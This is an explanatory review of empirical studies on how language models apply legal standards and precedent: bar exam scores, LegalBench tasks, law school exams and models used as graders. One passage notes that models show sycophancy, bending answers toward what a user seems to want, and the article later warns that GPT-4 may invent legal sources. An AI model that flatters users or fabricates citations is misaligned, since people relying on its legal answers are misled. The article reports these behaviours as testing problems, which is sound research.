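# How Well Language Models Apply Legal Standards and Precedents: The Empirical Evidence

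## What it means to apply a legal standard, and how a model can be tested on it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what comes next. People ask them legal questions, and since 2022 researchers have tested how good the answers are. Researchers have given the models bar exams and asked them to tell one court decision from another. They have also compared the models' output with the rulings of real courts, the choices of judges in experiments, and what ordinary people call reasonable. A model can do well on one test and badly on another because the tests measure different things.

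The results also matter outside legal practice. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, propose that a society's law records its values and that an AI system could learn them from it. They cite legal test scores in support. Whether the scores support that argument depends on how researchers obtained them.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule because its condition is fixed in advance, and a radar gun can show whether a driver met it. A shop's duty to take reasonable care in clearing up a spill is a standard because applying it takes judgment about the circumstances. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco use both examples in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, and point out that no law sets a time limit, such as three minutes, for a grocery store to mop the floor. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards*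 that rules get their content before people act and usually cost more to write, while standards get theirs afterwards and cost more to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for courts later judging what they did.

Michigan's law on hazards in stores shows how stating a legal standard differs from applying it. A storekeeper there is liable for a hazard if he or his staff negligently caused it, if he knew about it, or if it had been there long enough that he should have known about it. Lawyers call this last condition constructive notice. In *Clark v. Kmart Corporation* (2001), which FindLaw reproduces, Annie Clark slipped on loose grapes in a closed checkout lane at about 3:30 in the morning. An employee testified that the lane would have closed by 2:30. The Michigan Supreme Court reasoned that a customer had probably dropped the grapes while the lane was still open, about an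 hour before the fall, and that a jury could find an hour long enough. The court did not set an hour as the limit for every case. The standard is meant to let another jury decide differently about another floor at another time of day.

"Reasonable" is also ambiguous in a way that affects every test in this field. It can refer to how long most shops take to clear a spill, or to how long they ought to take. In a 1932 opinion quoted in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025), Judge Learned Hand granted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but insisted that courts have the last word, because some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect of them is no excuse. Some scholars lean towards the first, empirical reading, or mix the two. Researchers therefore have no agreed source for the correct answer to "was that reasonable?"

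### Precedent

Much of a standard's content comes from decided cases. Courts in common law countries such as England and the United States usually cannot reconsider a question that an earlier case settled. *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a precedent counts as part of the law itself, so later courts have to apply it even where they think the earlier court got it wrong. Lower courts must follow higher ones, and most appeal courts must follow their own earlier decisions, with exceptions. The usual justifications are consistency between like cases, the expectations people have built on a decision, the ability to predict what a court will do, and the need for courts to make law where no legislature has. The entry notes that consistency is the weakest of these as a reason to repeat a mistake.

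A later court must follow a case's holding, the proposition of law for which the case is authority, but not other remarks in the judgment. Judges rarely state the holding in one sentence, so the reader has to construct it and choose how general to make it. In the standard teaching example, a court held a manufacturer liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The holding could cover only beverages, anything people consume, or any article that can injure if its maker is careless. Similarly, the holding in *Clark* could cover only grapes, closed checkout lanes, or any hazard when the evidence lets a jury infer how long it had been there.

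A court can avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means arguing that the precedent does not govern because the two cases differ in a way that matters. In *Easton v. Meijer*, a shopper who slipped on the contents of a peach cup relied on *Clark* (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2023). The shopper lost, and the Court of Appeals explained that the evidence in *Clark* showed roughly when the hazard arose, whereas in *Easton* a jury could only speculate about the timing.

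The Encyclopedia would reserve "distinguishing" for a narrower situation, in which the new case fits the old holding but the court avoids applying it by adding a fact to the holding's conditions. If the old holding was "A, B and C, so the plaintiff wins", the later court may rule "A, B, C and also D, so the defendant wins". It may not pick a D that was already present in the first case, because that would mean the first case was wrong. Researchers who test models tend to use the broader sense. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) counts a difference as a distinction if the new case lacks a fact that favoured the precedent's winner (as in *Easton*) or contains an extra fact that favours the other side.

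Overruling is more drastic than distinguishing, because the later court declares the earlier decision wrong and takes away its binding force. Any court may distinguish a precedent, even one set by a higher court, but only some courts may overrule one, and they generally need more than disagreement to do so. The US Supreme Court has said it requires a special justification, or at least "strong grounds", before overruling a constitutional precedent, as Murrill (2018) reports in *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*.

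A precedent can also lose authority without being overruled. In 1983, a Michigan appeals panel held in *Ritter v. Meijer* that a jury could infer that a grape had been on the floor for a while from the fact that it had been stepped on. The appeals panel in *Clark* declined to follow *Ritter*. The Michigan Supreme Court then decided *Clark* on other evidence and found it unnecessary to say whether *Ritter* was right. Twenty-two years later, the *Easton* court was still "assuming" that *Ritter* kept some value. Test writers who ask whether a case is still good law will encounter cases like *Ritter*, for which neither yes nor no is a good answer.

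### One dispute in four steps

American law schools teach students to organize a legal analysis into issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a large collection of test tasks built around these steps. An invented dispute shows what each step involves.

A camera records a jar of olive oil breaking in a Nashville grocery at 5:05 on a Saturday afternoon. At 5:20 an employee walks down the aisle without stopping. No one has put out a sign by 5:40, when a customer slips and breaks her wrist.

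The issue is whether the shop should have known about the oil in time to do something about it. A lawyer would look for the rule in Tennessee decisions such as *Tezozomoc Alcantar v. Dolgencorp, LLC* (2024). The customer has to prove the ordinary elements of negligence, which are a duty of care, conduct that fell short of it, an injury, and two kinds of causal link between the conduct and the injury. She must also show that the shop created the hazard or had notice of it. Notice can be constructive if the hazard was there long enough that a shop taking reasonable care would have discovered it.

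Applying the rule is the hard part, because someone has to weigh the facts and the rule does not set how much weight each one gets. The customer can argue that thirty-five minutes is a fairly long time in a busy shop and that an employee passed within sight of the oil. The shop can respond that clear oil on a pale floor is difficult to see, and perhaps that its staff inspect every aisle once an hour, as other shops do. The customer probably has enough evidence to go before a jury.

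If the camera had been broken and no employee had passed, nobody could say when the jar fell, and the shop would cite *Easton*, a Michigan decision that a Tennessee judge may find persuasive but need not follow. If the camera had been broken but an employee had already been mopping in the next aisle, the case would be close to *Alcantar*. The shopper in that case could not say how long spilled milk had been on the floor, but still defeated the shop's attempt to end the case before trial because there was evidence that the staff knew of the spill and had made it worse with a mop. Small changes of fact reverse the result, yet a reader who has only memorised "the customer wins spill cases" will get two of the three versions right without applying the legal standard.

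### Putting the question to a model

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function from text to text, which takes a user's prompt and returns a response. The model builds the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its developers fitted to a very large body of writing. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same response. At higher settings, the model sometimes chooses less likely tokens, so the responses vary.

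A model's answers to the same question can vary even at temperature zero, so one answer per question is weak evidence. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models each of 500 difficult questions 20 times at temperature zero to count the questions on which the answer changed.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect a model's answers. Models tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy, and a model given both versions of a dispute can adjust one answer to agree with the other. Arbel's remedy is to open a fresh session for every question through the developer's programming interface, where nothing carries over from earlier sessions, and to assign versions of a story to sessions at random, as one would with human subjects. This keeps the answers from influencing each other, but all the sessions use the same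 model, so the spread of their answers need not resemble the spread of opinion in a population.

### Five yardsticks

Every score in this literature comes from comparing a model's answers with an answer key, an expert grader's judgment, a court's ruling, the decisions of judges in an experiment, or lay people's survey responses.

When a test has an answer key, the right answer is whatever the test's writers recorded as right. LegalBench works this way. Its 162 tasks come from 36 data sources, and legal professionals wrote or selected them. Zhang and colleagues use a program to compute the key by applying formal rules to invented pairs of cases. Keys make scoring easy and repeatable, but they suit rules better than standards because someone must decide beforehand that a close question has one correct answer.

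An expert grades a free-form answer much as a law professor marks an essay, and an answer counts as right if it satisfies the grader. Of the five methods, only this one naturally gives credit for the application step, where a good argument for the losing side deserves marks. But the score depends on who the grader is, how strictly they mark, and whether they know that a machine wrote the answer.

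Researchers who use court rulings take decided cases, remove the outcome and ask the model to predict it. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the court did, but courts can disagree on identical facts. In *Clark*, the jury found for the Clarks, the Court of Appeals found for Kmart by two votes to one, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. A model that predicted a win for Kmart would have been correct for the Court of Appeals and wrong for the Supreme Court. A model can also predict outcomes successfully without applying any law. Arbel notes that the party of the president who nominated a US Supreme Court justice strongly predicts the outcome in politically charged cases.

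Experiments on judges avoid some of this. The researchers write a case file, change one detail for half of the judges (such as how sympathetic a party is) and see whether the decisions change. Later researchers can give a model the same files. The right answer is then the pattern in the judges' decisions, which may be one that nobody would defend. If judges lean towards the sympathetic party and the model does not, the model has failed to match the judges but may have followed the law more closely.

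The rationale for surveying people without legal training is that a reasonableness standard governs ordinary people and juries apply it. Patel and colleagues recruited 500 participants online. They asked about half of them for the reasonable amount of twenty-five things, such as the hours of notice a landlord gives before entering and the minutes a traffic stop should take, and asked the rest for the ideal amount. They then asked 26 models the "reasonable" questions, 20 times each. The correct answer in such a study is the distribution of people's opinions. Arbel instead tests whether changing the facts of a story moves a model's judgments in the same direction as people's. Learned Hand's objection applies to both tests, because a common view may not be what a court should require.

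### What a percentage hides

Suppose a test contains 1,000 appeals, of which the courts dismissed 780. A program that answers "dismissed" every time, without reading the appeals, scores 78%. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer. A model that scores 80% gets 20 more cases right than the baseline.

The model may also have learned very little. Suppose it is right on 760 of the 780 dismissals and 40 of the 220 successful appeals. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it misses 82% of the successful appeals, where a prediction would have been useful. The average of its accuracy on the two groups (97% and 18%) is about 58%, compared with 50% for the program that predicts dismissal every time without reading the case. If the test had only 100 appeals, the gap between 78% and 80% would be two cases, and chance differences in which cases were sampled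 would move the score by about four points.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the chance of guessing correctly varies by task. In the hardest task that Zhang and colleagues set, a model must name every significant distinction between two cases and nothing else, and an answer with a single omission scores zero. Guessing would almost never succeed there, so 30% on that task is a much better result than 30% on yes-or-no questions.

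Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. FindLaw's copy of *Clark* is on the open web, so a model trained on web text may well have processed the opinion. If it correctly answers a question about a shopper who slipped on grapes in a closed checkout lane, the answer could be recall. Arbel compares this to a student memorising the answer key instead of learning the formulas. Recall is harder to separate from skill in law than in mathematics, because knowing what *Clark* decided is part of a lawyer's job. Researchers want recall when they are testing whether a model knows the law, but it spoils a test of whether the model can apply that law to new facts. To test application, researchers write new disputes or use rulings issued after the model's training data ends.

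## Bar exams and law school exams

Most American states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they practise, and many use the same one, the Uniform Bar Exam. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes its format. The exam takes twelve hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six half-hour essays on subjects such as contracts and evidence, and 80 from two performance tests. In each performance test, examinees get a file of facts and a small library of legal materials and have ninety minutes to write, for example, a memo.

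The exam combines all points into one total, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. About one in five people fail on their first attempt.

### How GPT-4 got 297 points

Katz and colleagues gave the whole exam to GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. For the multiple-choice part, they used a full-length practice exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the real one. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, averaged over repeated runs. The student average was 68.0%, the earlier ChatGPT got 49.2%, and random guessing would average 25%.

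GPT-4 did worst relative to students in torts, the field that includes reasonable care, where it scored 64.9% and students scored 71%. The researchers also had GPT-4 rank the answer options, and it put the correct one last in about 15% of the torts questions. But torts makes up only about a seventh of the 200 questions, so the gap between GPT-4 and students is about two questions.

The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers submitted each sub-question separately, after light editing to make it a full sentence. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, then compared GPT-4's answers with essays that state bars publish as good examples, and agreed on a score out of six for each. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tests, and in most states a four is a pass. The lowest scores went to answers with legal errors. In one, GPT-4 misapplied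 the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many law students also get wrong.

A score of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, which gives 84 of the 120 essay points and 56 of the 80 performance points. Adding 157 points for multiple choice brings the total to 297, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

### Where the "top 10%" came from

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the basis for this claim. OpenAI's technical report explains how the company calculated percentiles for several other exams but not for this one, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish any. The most likely source he found is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam for OpenAI. The footnote cites a percentile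 chart that is "generally available online" and puts GPT-4 near the 90th percentile.

The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. (OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 was 298, one point more than Katz and colleagues published.)

February is a poor month for comparison because many people who fail in July retake the exam then. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 examinees were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

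Even in July, roughly 23% of examinees nationally are retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-timers alone. Their score distribution is not public, so he assumed it was normal. The National Conference reports a mean of 143.8 for first-timers on multiple choice and scales the written half to match, so their mean total should be about 287.6. He estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate as (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is how many standard deviations from the mean the pass mark must be to match the observed failure rate. His conversion table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

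The last comparison is with people who passed, since they are the ones who become lawyers. Martínez removed the 31 of every 100 first-time takers who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 had outscored 62 of the 100, including those 31, so it outscored 31 of the remaining 69, or 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is his table's figure for a score of 300.) For the written half alone, he removed everyone who scored below 135, half of 270. He admits that this is a simplification, because some people with weak essays still pass overall.

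| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

All of these percentiles assume that the score of 298 is correct, but Martínez doubts the written half of it. Official graders use a detailed point sheet for each question. They are trained, and they first practise on a shared set of 30 anonymous essays until they agree. Katz and colleagues had no point sheet and no such training, and they knew they were grading a model. The scores their "good" examples had received are also unknown. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half.

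Scaling is another problem. Bar examiners adjust the written scores to the spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the points a 4.2 earns depend on how well the other examinees wrote. Katz and colleagues had no other examinees, and the points they reported match a simple proportion of the maximum.

Despite all this, GPT-4's passing result holds. It scored 158 points on multiple choice, so it needed 112 from the written half to reach 270. By Martínez's figures, fewer than 5% of first-time test takers score that low. He accepts that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

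The published version of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, which lists Martínez's 2023 draft among its references, also relies on GPT-4's passing score. Katz and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce the official grading. They say that they graded conservatively, that outside readers gave selected answers the same scores or higher, and that GPT-4 would probably have passed with much weaker essays. They have put all of its answers online for readers to judge. This supports their claim that GPT-4 passed well, but it does not support the percentile OpenAI reported.

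Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test, 50 times in all, and got almost the same accuracy (75.6%). Changing the temperature made no significant difference, but the prompt mattered. Accuracy was 70.9% when the prompt said only "Please answer the following question" and 79.5% when it included detailed instructions and several worked examples. Among people who passed, that moves GPT-4 from the 48th percentile on multiple choice to the 82nd, a bigger change than any choice of comparison group makes for that half of the exam.

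### Law school exams and newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, but work from 2026 still cites its bar exam results. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, is one example. Newer models have scores on law school exams, which cover fewer subjects in more depth.

In an early test, professors at the University of Minnesota graded ChatGPT's exams blind and gave it an average of about C+, according to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026). Its essays were well organized and often stated the rules correctly, but they missed issues and applied the law in little depth. GPT-4 did somewhat better in a 2023 study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, which Martínez cites, earning grades from C− in criminal law to B in tax.

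In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested dozens of later models on 7,537 questions in English and German, drawn from 340 exams given by the University of Zurich's law faculty between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 2,841 are open questions with a reference answer. GPT-5 did best on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 67.4, GPT-4o 56.9, and the smallest Llama model 10.0. The models did better on international law than on questions specific to Switzerland. The researchers did not have the students' results, so it is unclear what grade a 70 would have earned in Zurich. The exams were also on a public website, so the models may have seen them in training.

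Each multiple-choice question lists several statements about the law, and the options are different combinations of them, only one of which is right. Fan and colleagues varied only the number of options in 385 five-statement questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right with four options and 35.6% with all 32 possible combinations. Someone who knew whether each statement was true would do equally well in both versions, so a good part of the higher score comes from eliminating options or guessing. The lower score is still consistent with judging most individual statements correctly. A model that judged each statement correctly 81% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in only about 35% of questions.

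Fan and colleagues later gave newer models the 16-option test, where guessing would score about 6%. GPT-5.2 got 52.5% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, a 2026 model, got 52.4%.

In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions, then compared AI answers with their colleagues' without knowing which were which. The AI answer won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. The professors marked 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the human ones. This result and the C+ measure different things. The Stanford professors chose the better of two tutor-style explanations, which doesn't show what grade either would get in an exam.

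### Who grades the essays

Experienced graders disagree a lot about written answers. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 would mean that the grades reflected only differences between the essays, and the reliability of all 17 professors' average grades was 0.96. In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points. Graders also tend to give more credit for length and legal jargon, which language models produce easily.

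Graders agree more closely when they use a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and what each part is worth. On one German mock exam, the spread in scores was 5.3 points without a point scheme and 2.9 with one. But it is hard to write a rubric that is fair to an unexpected answer. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model solution.

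Suppose an exam uses the broken jar of olive oil in Nashville and gives four points for discussing whether the shop had notice of the spill and six for discussing the consequences if it did. A student who argues well that the shop had no notice never reaches the second part. Marking her out of ten penalizes a legitimate answer, but marking her out of four can give her full marks for much less work. Nagl thinks the examiner has to decide how to handle such cases.

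Researchers now often use language models as graders because experts are slow and expensive. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 205 student exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. The idea came from co-author Eric Posner of the University of Chicago, who had a model regrade his contracts exam months after he had released the grades. Its grades closely matched his, although he had given it little guidance. Nagl reports that in the full study, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at between 0.66 and 0.80 with only a simple prompt, and at between 0.78 and 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Asking the model to score each element of the rubric separately did not help.

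One professor regraded a question, and the two sets of human grades were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Posner says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every exam probably has a range of reasonable grades rather than a single right one. He suggests using a model to flag exams for a second look when its grade is far from the professor's. His co-author Daniel Schwarcz told the ABA Journal that he won't let AI grade first, because students expect a human to do it.

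A rubric does not always help a model this much. *GradeLegal* (2026) compared 27 models with expert graders on 87 German student answers, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nagl reports that with both a sample solution and a grading scheme, GPT-5's agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, though there were only 16 public law answers. The same materials made GPT-5.1 agree less with the experts.

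High correlation also doesn't mean that the grades are right. If a model gave every student three points too many, the correlation would be perfect, but some students who should fail would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports much larger errors on the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides public procurement disputes. The official committee failed all three judgments that models had written, for fundamental errors, and gave them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. According to Nagl, a model that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90.

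This matters for GPT-5's score of 70.2 on the Zurich questions, because models graded those answers too. Fan and colleagues had three models compare each answer with the reference answer and kept the lowest of the three scores. They checked this method on 50 answers that three legal experts had also graded. For each expert, they tested whether the models' score or that expert's score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The models' score was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. That is good evidence that the models can serve as an additional expert grader on typical answers. But the experts were almost two points apart on a ten-point scale, and the models differed most from them on the answers where the experts disagreed most. Answers to questions that depend on a standard like reasonable care are likely to be among these. Scoring against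 a single reference answer also tends to penalize a sound argument for the other side.

### Why a pass says less about a model

A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does. States rely on it because people who have the abilities it tests usually also have others that it doesn't test. Someone who can spot the issue in an unfamiliar essay question after years of law school can probably also read a contract carefully and realize when to look something up. There is much less reason to expect a language model that does well on the exam to have those other abilities.

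GPT-4 scored at about the 79th percentile of first-time takers on the multiple-choice half of the exam, but at about the 42nd on the written half. Martínez expects human scores on the two halves to correlate closely, so a gap like this would be unusual for a person. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a similar gap in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian law exams. It beat the top human scorers on every objective exam, but on the written papers all five graders gave the human answers a higher total, by 9 to 50 points.

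Japanese results suggest the same, although the multiple-choice and essay scores come from different models. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports that a specially trained model scored 96 on the multiple-choice part of the 2024 bar exam, where 93 is a pass. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave essays by general-purpose models such as o3 and GPT-4o an average of 25.6 out of 100. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but higher scores would not show that the abilities now go together as they do in people.

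Another difference is that people take the exam without books, while a model has processed an enormous amount of legal text in training and in effect takes it with the books open. Martínez thinks this makes the comparison too favorable to GPT-4. OpenAI checked for Katz and colleagues that the exam questions were not in the training data, but the check did not cover textbooks and cases about the same rules.

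The performance tests are the best evidence against the objection that GPT-4 relies on memory. Each test supplies a library of law from an invented state, and examinees must apply it even where it conflicts with the real law they know. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to have trouble with this, but it mostly stayed within the materials and scored as well as it did on the ordinary essays. In one answer, it correctly explained that a court could annul a marriage but could not divide the couple's property, because it had no authority over the wife or over property outside the state. A model that could only recall law would struggle to do this. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two tests that the researchers graded themselves, but it suggests that GPT-4 could apply unfamiliar rules to new facts.

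The percentiles, even the corrected ones, deserve less attention than they got. A lawyer gains nothing from a bar score above the pass mark, so many people presumably stop studying once they feel safe. The exam covers general American law rather than the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. The exam also doesn't directly test whether a candidate would make up a case and cite it to a judge. Few people who pass would do that, so examiners don't need to test people for it, but Katz and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may still invent sources.

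## Benchmarks that split legal reasoning into separate tasks

LegalBench has separate tasks for spotting the issue, recalling the rule, and applying it, so each step gets its own score. A bar exam score does not show which of these steps led a model to a wrong answer.

### What is in LegalBench

In August 2022, Guha and colleagues put out a public call for tasks. They asked contributors for tasks that involved interesting reasoning or were useful in practice. The 40 contributors include practising lawyers and law professors. Some tasks reuse published datasets, others use unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier research, and the rest are new. Tasks have 563 questions on average and at least 50 each. In 112 of the 162 tasks, the model chooses between two answers, usually yes and no.

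Seventeen tasks test issue-spotting. In one, the model has to determine whether a post from a legal advice forum concerns public benefits. The correct answer is yes for a sample post by someone on social services who has been told to hand over a year of bank information and doesn't know why.

Five tasks test rule-recall, so their prompts leave out the rule. One question asks for the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court, and the answer key lists "numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy".

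Twelve tasks test rule-conclusion, in which the model gets a rule and some facts and must give the outcome. The same twelve test rule-application when the prompt also asks for an explanation. Another 118 test interpretation, such as whether a contract clause lets one company audit another's books. The last ten test rhetorical understanding, such as whether a sentence in a judgment defines a term.

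### Hearsay, from the facts to the label

One of the twelve rule-conclusion tasks is about hearsay, a kind of evidence that American courts generally exclude. A statement is hearsay if someone made it out of court and a party introduces it to prove that what it asserts is true.

In one item, the court must decide whether Henry negligently hit Kelly with his car. The evidence is Kelly's statement that a witness told her after the crash that Henry had been on his phone while driving. The witness told Kelly this out of court, and the witness's statement helps to prove negligence only if it is true, so the evidence is hearsay and the label is "yes".

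Suppose the court instead had to decide whether the witness was conscious after the crash. The same words would show that the witness could speak, whether or not Henry was on his phone, so the label would be "no".

GPT-4 did badly on items like this second version. Guha and colleagues sorted the hearsay items into five groups. GPT-4 got 97% of the 29 ordinary hearsay items right, 93% of the 14 about statements made in court, and all 19 about conduct that communicates nothing. It got 75% of the 12 items about gestures such as pointing, which can count as statements. But it got only 45% of the 20 items in which a party introduced an out-of-court statement for some reason other than its truth, where guessing would get about half.

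These percentages amount to about 78 correct answers out of 94, or 83%. A program that applied only half of the rule, labelling every out-of-court statement or gesture as hearsay whatever the reason for introducing it, would get 74, so GPT-4 did barely better. The groups are small and GPT-4 is an old model, but a single accuracy figure for a newer model could hide the same kind of gap.

### How graders marked the explanations

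LegalBench scores the model's explanation only on rule-application tasks. Someone with legal training marked each answer separately for correctness and analysis, using a guide that lists the inferences it should contain. An explanation counts as correct if it reaches the right outcome without errors of law, fact, logic or arithmetic. It counts as containing analysis if it connects the facts to the rule.

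For example, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike, and the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, or the common law governs the contract. "The Code, because the Code covers goods" is correct but contains no analysis, because it leaves out the inference that a bike is a good. GPT-4's explanation of the Henry item listed the parts of the hearsay rule and gave the right answer, but it failed on analysis because it never explained what Henry's phone had to do with negligence.

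Grading explanations also catches right answers that models reach for wrong reasons. Federal courts can hear certain disputes if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. In one item, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court has no jurisdiction and noted that the amount was too small, but it also claimed that the parties failed the citizenship test because they came from different states, which is what the test requires. The answer counts as right under rule-conclusion and wrong under rule-application. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, argue for testing the reasoning as well as the result because a model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps.

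Even so, rule-application in LegalBench is much easier than applying a standard like reasonable care. Guha and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer, and they warn that the benchmark is not useful where "reasonable minds may differ". The trademark task, in which the model sorts product names by how distinctive they are, is probably the closest to applying a standard. GPT-4 correctly sorted every generic name and every invented word, but only 72% of the names that describe the product and 70% of those that merely suggest something about it. The difference between describing and suggesting is a matter of degree. The weaker GPT-3.5 did just as well on the descriptive names (73%).

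### Scores in 2023 and 2026

Guha and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023. The table gives the results for the three large commercial ones.

| Type | Tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Rule-application: correct | same 12 | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
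| Rule-application: analysis | same 12 | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Interpretation | 118 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

Most classification scores average the accuracy on each possible answer, so guessing on a yes-or-no task gets about 50. GPT-3.5's 60.9 on issue-spotting is therefore a poor result, and a much smaller open model, Flan-T5-XXL, beat it with 66.0. GPT-4's lead was largest on issue-spotting and smallest on rule-recall, where Claude-1 beat it on three of the five tasks.

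These scores are out of date. Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs Guha and colleagues' tasks on new models as they appear. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.6%, and the model in 50th place was less than five points behind. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.2%, so scores have risen by about six points in almost two years. Newer models don't always score higher, as GPT-5.2 scored 82.8% and the older GPT-5 scored 86.0%.

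A benchmark is saturated when the best scores cluster near the top and no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Saturation is common well beyond law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated in months.

Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 118 test interpretation, so overall scores are a poor guide to whether models still differ on a particular type of task. A perfect score on rule recall would have raised GPT-4's 2023 average across all tasks by only about 1.3 points. Two models with nearly the same overall score today could still differ a lot in how well they recall rules.

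It is also unclear how far scores can rise above 88.6%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, and there seems to be no published audit of LegalBench's labels. One rule-recall question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The key lists Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered that they are primarily in Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, and added that Rule 4 also has notice requirements. It got no credit, although the question doesn't specify which notice it means. If 5% of the labels were wrong or debatable in this way, a perfect lawyer would score around 95%.

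### Finding an issue that nobody has named

Sixteen of the 17 issue-spotting tasks use posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, and each covers one area of law. GPT-4 scored above 95% on immigration, traffic and estates, but only 70.6% on torts. Torts was also the field where it lagged furthest behind law students on the bar exam.

Saying whether a named area of law applies is much easier than finding the issues in a client's story. If the customer who slipped on olive oil in Nashville had posted her account on Reddit, the LegalBench question would be whether the post involves torts, and the answer would obviously be yes. Her lawyer would have to realize without prompting that the case depends on how long the oil had been there and whether the passing employee should have noticed it, and would also have to ask whether she was looking where she was going. A model could miss all of these issues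 without lowering its LegalBench score.

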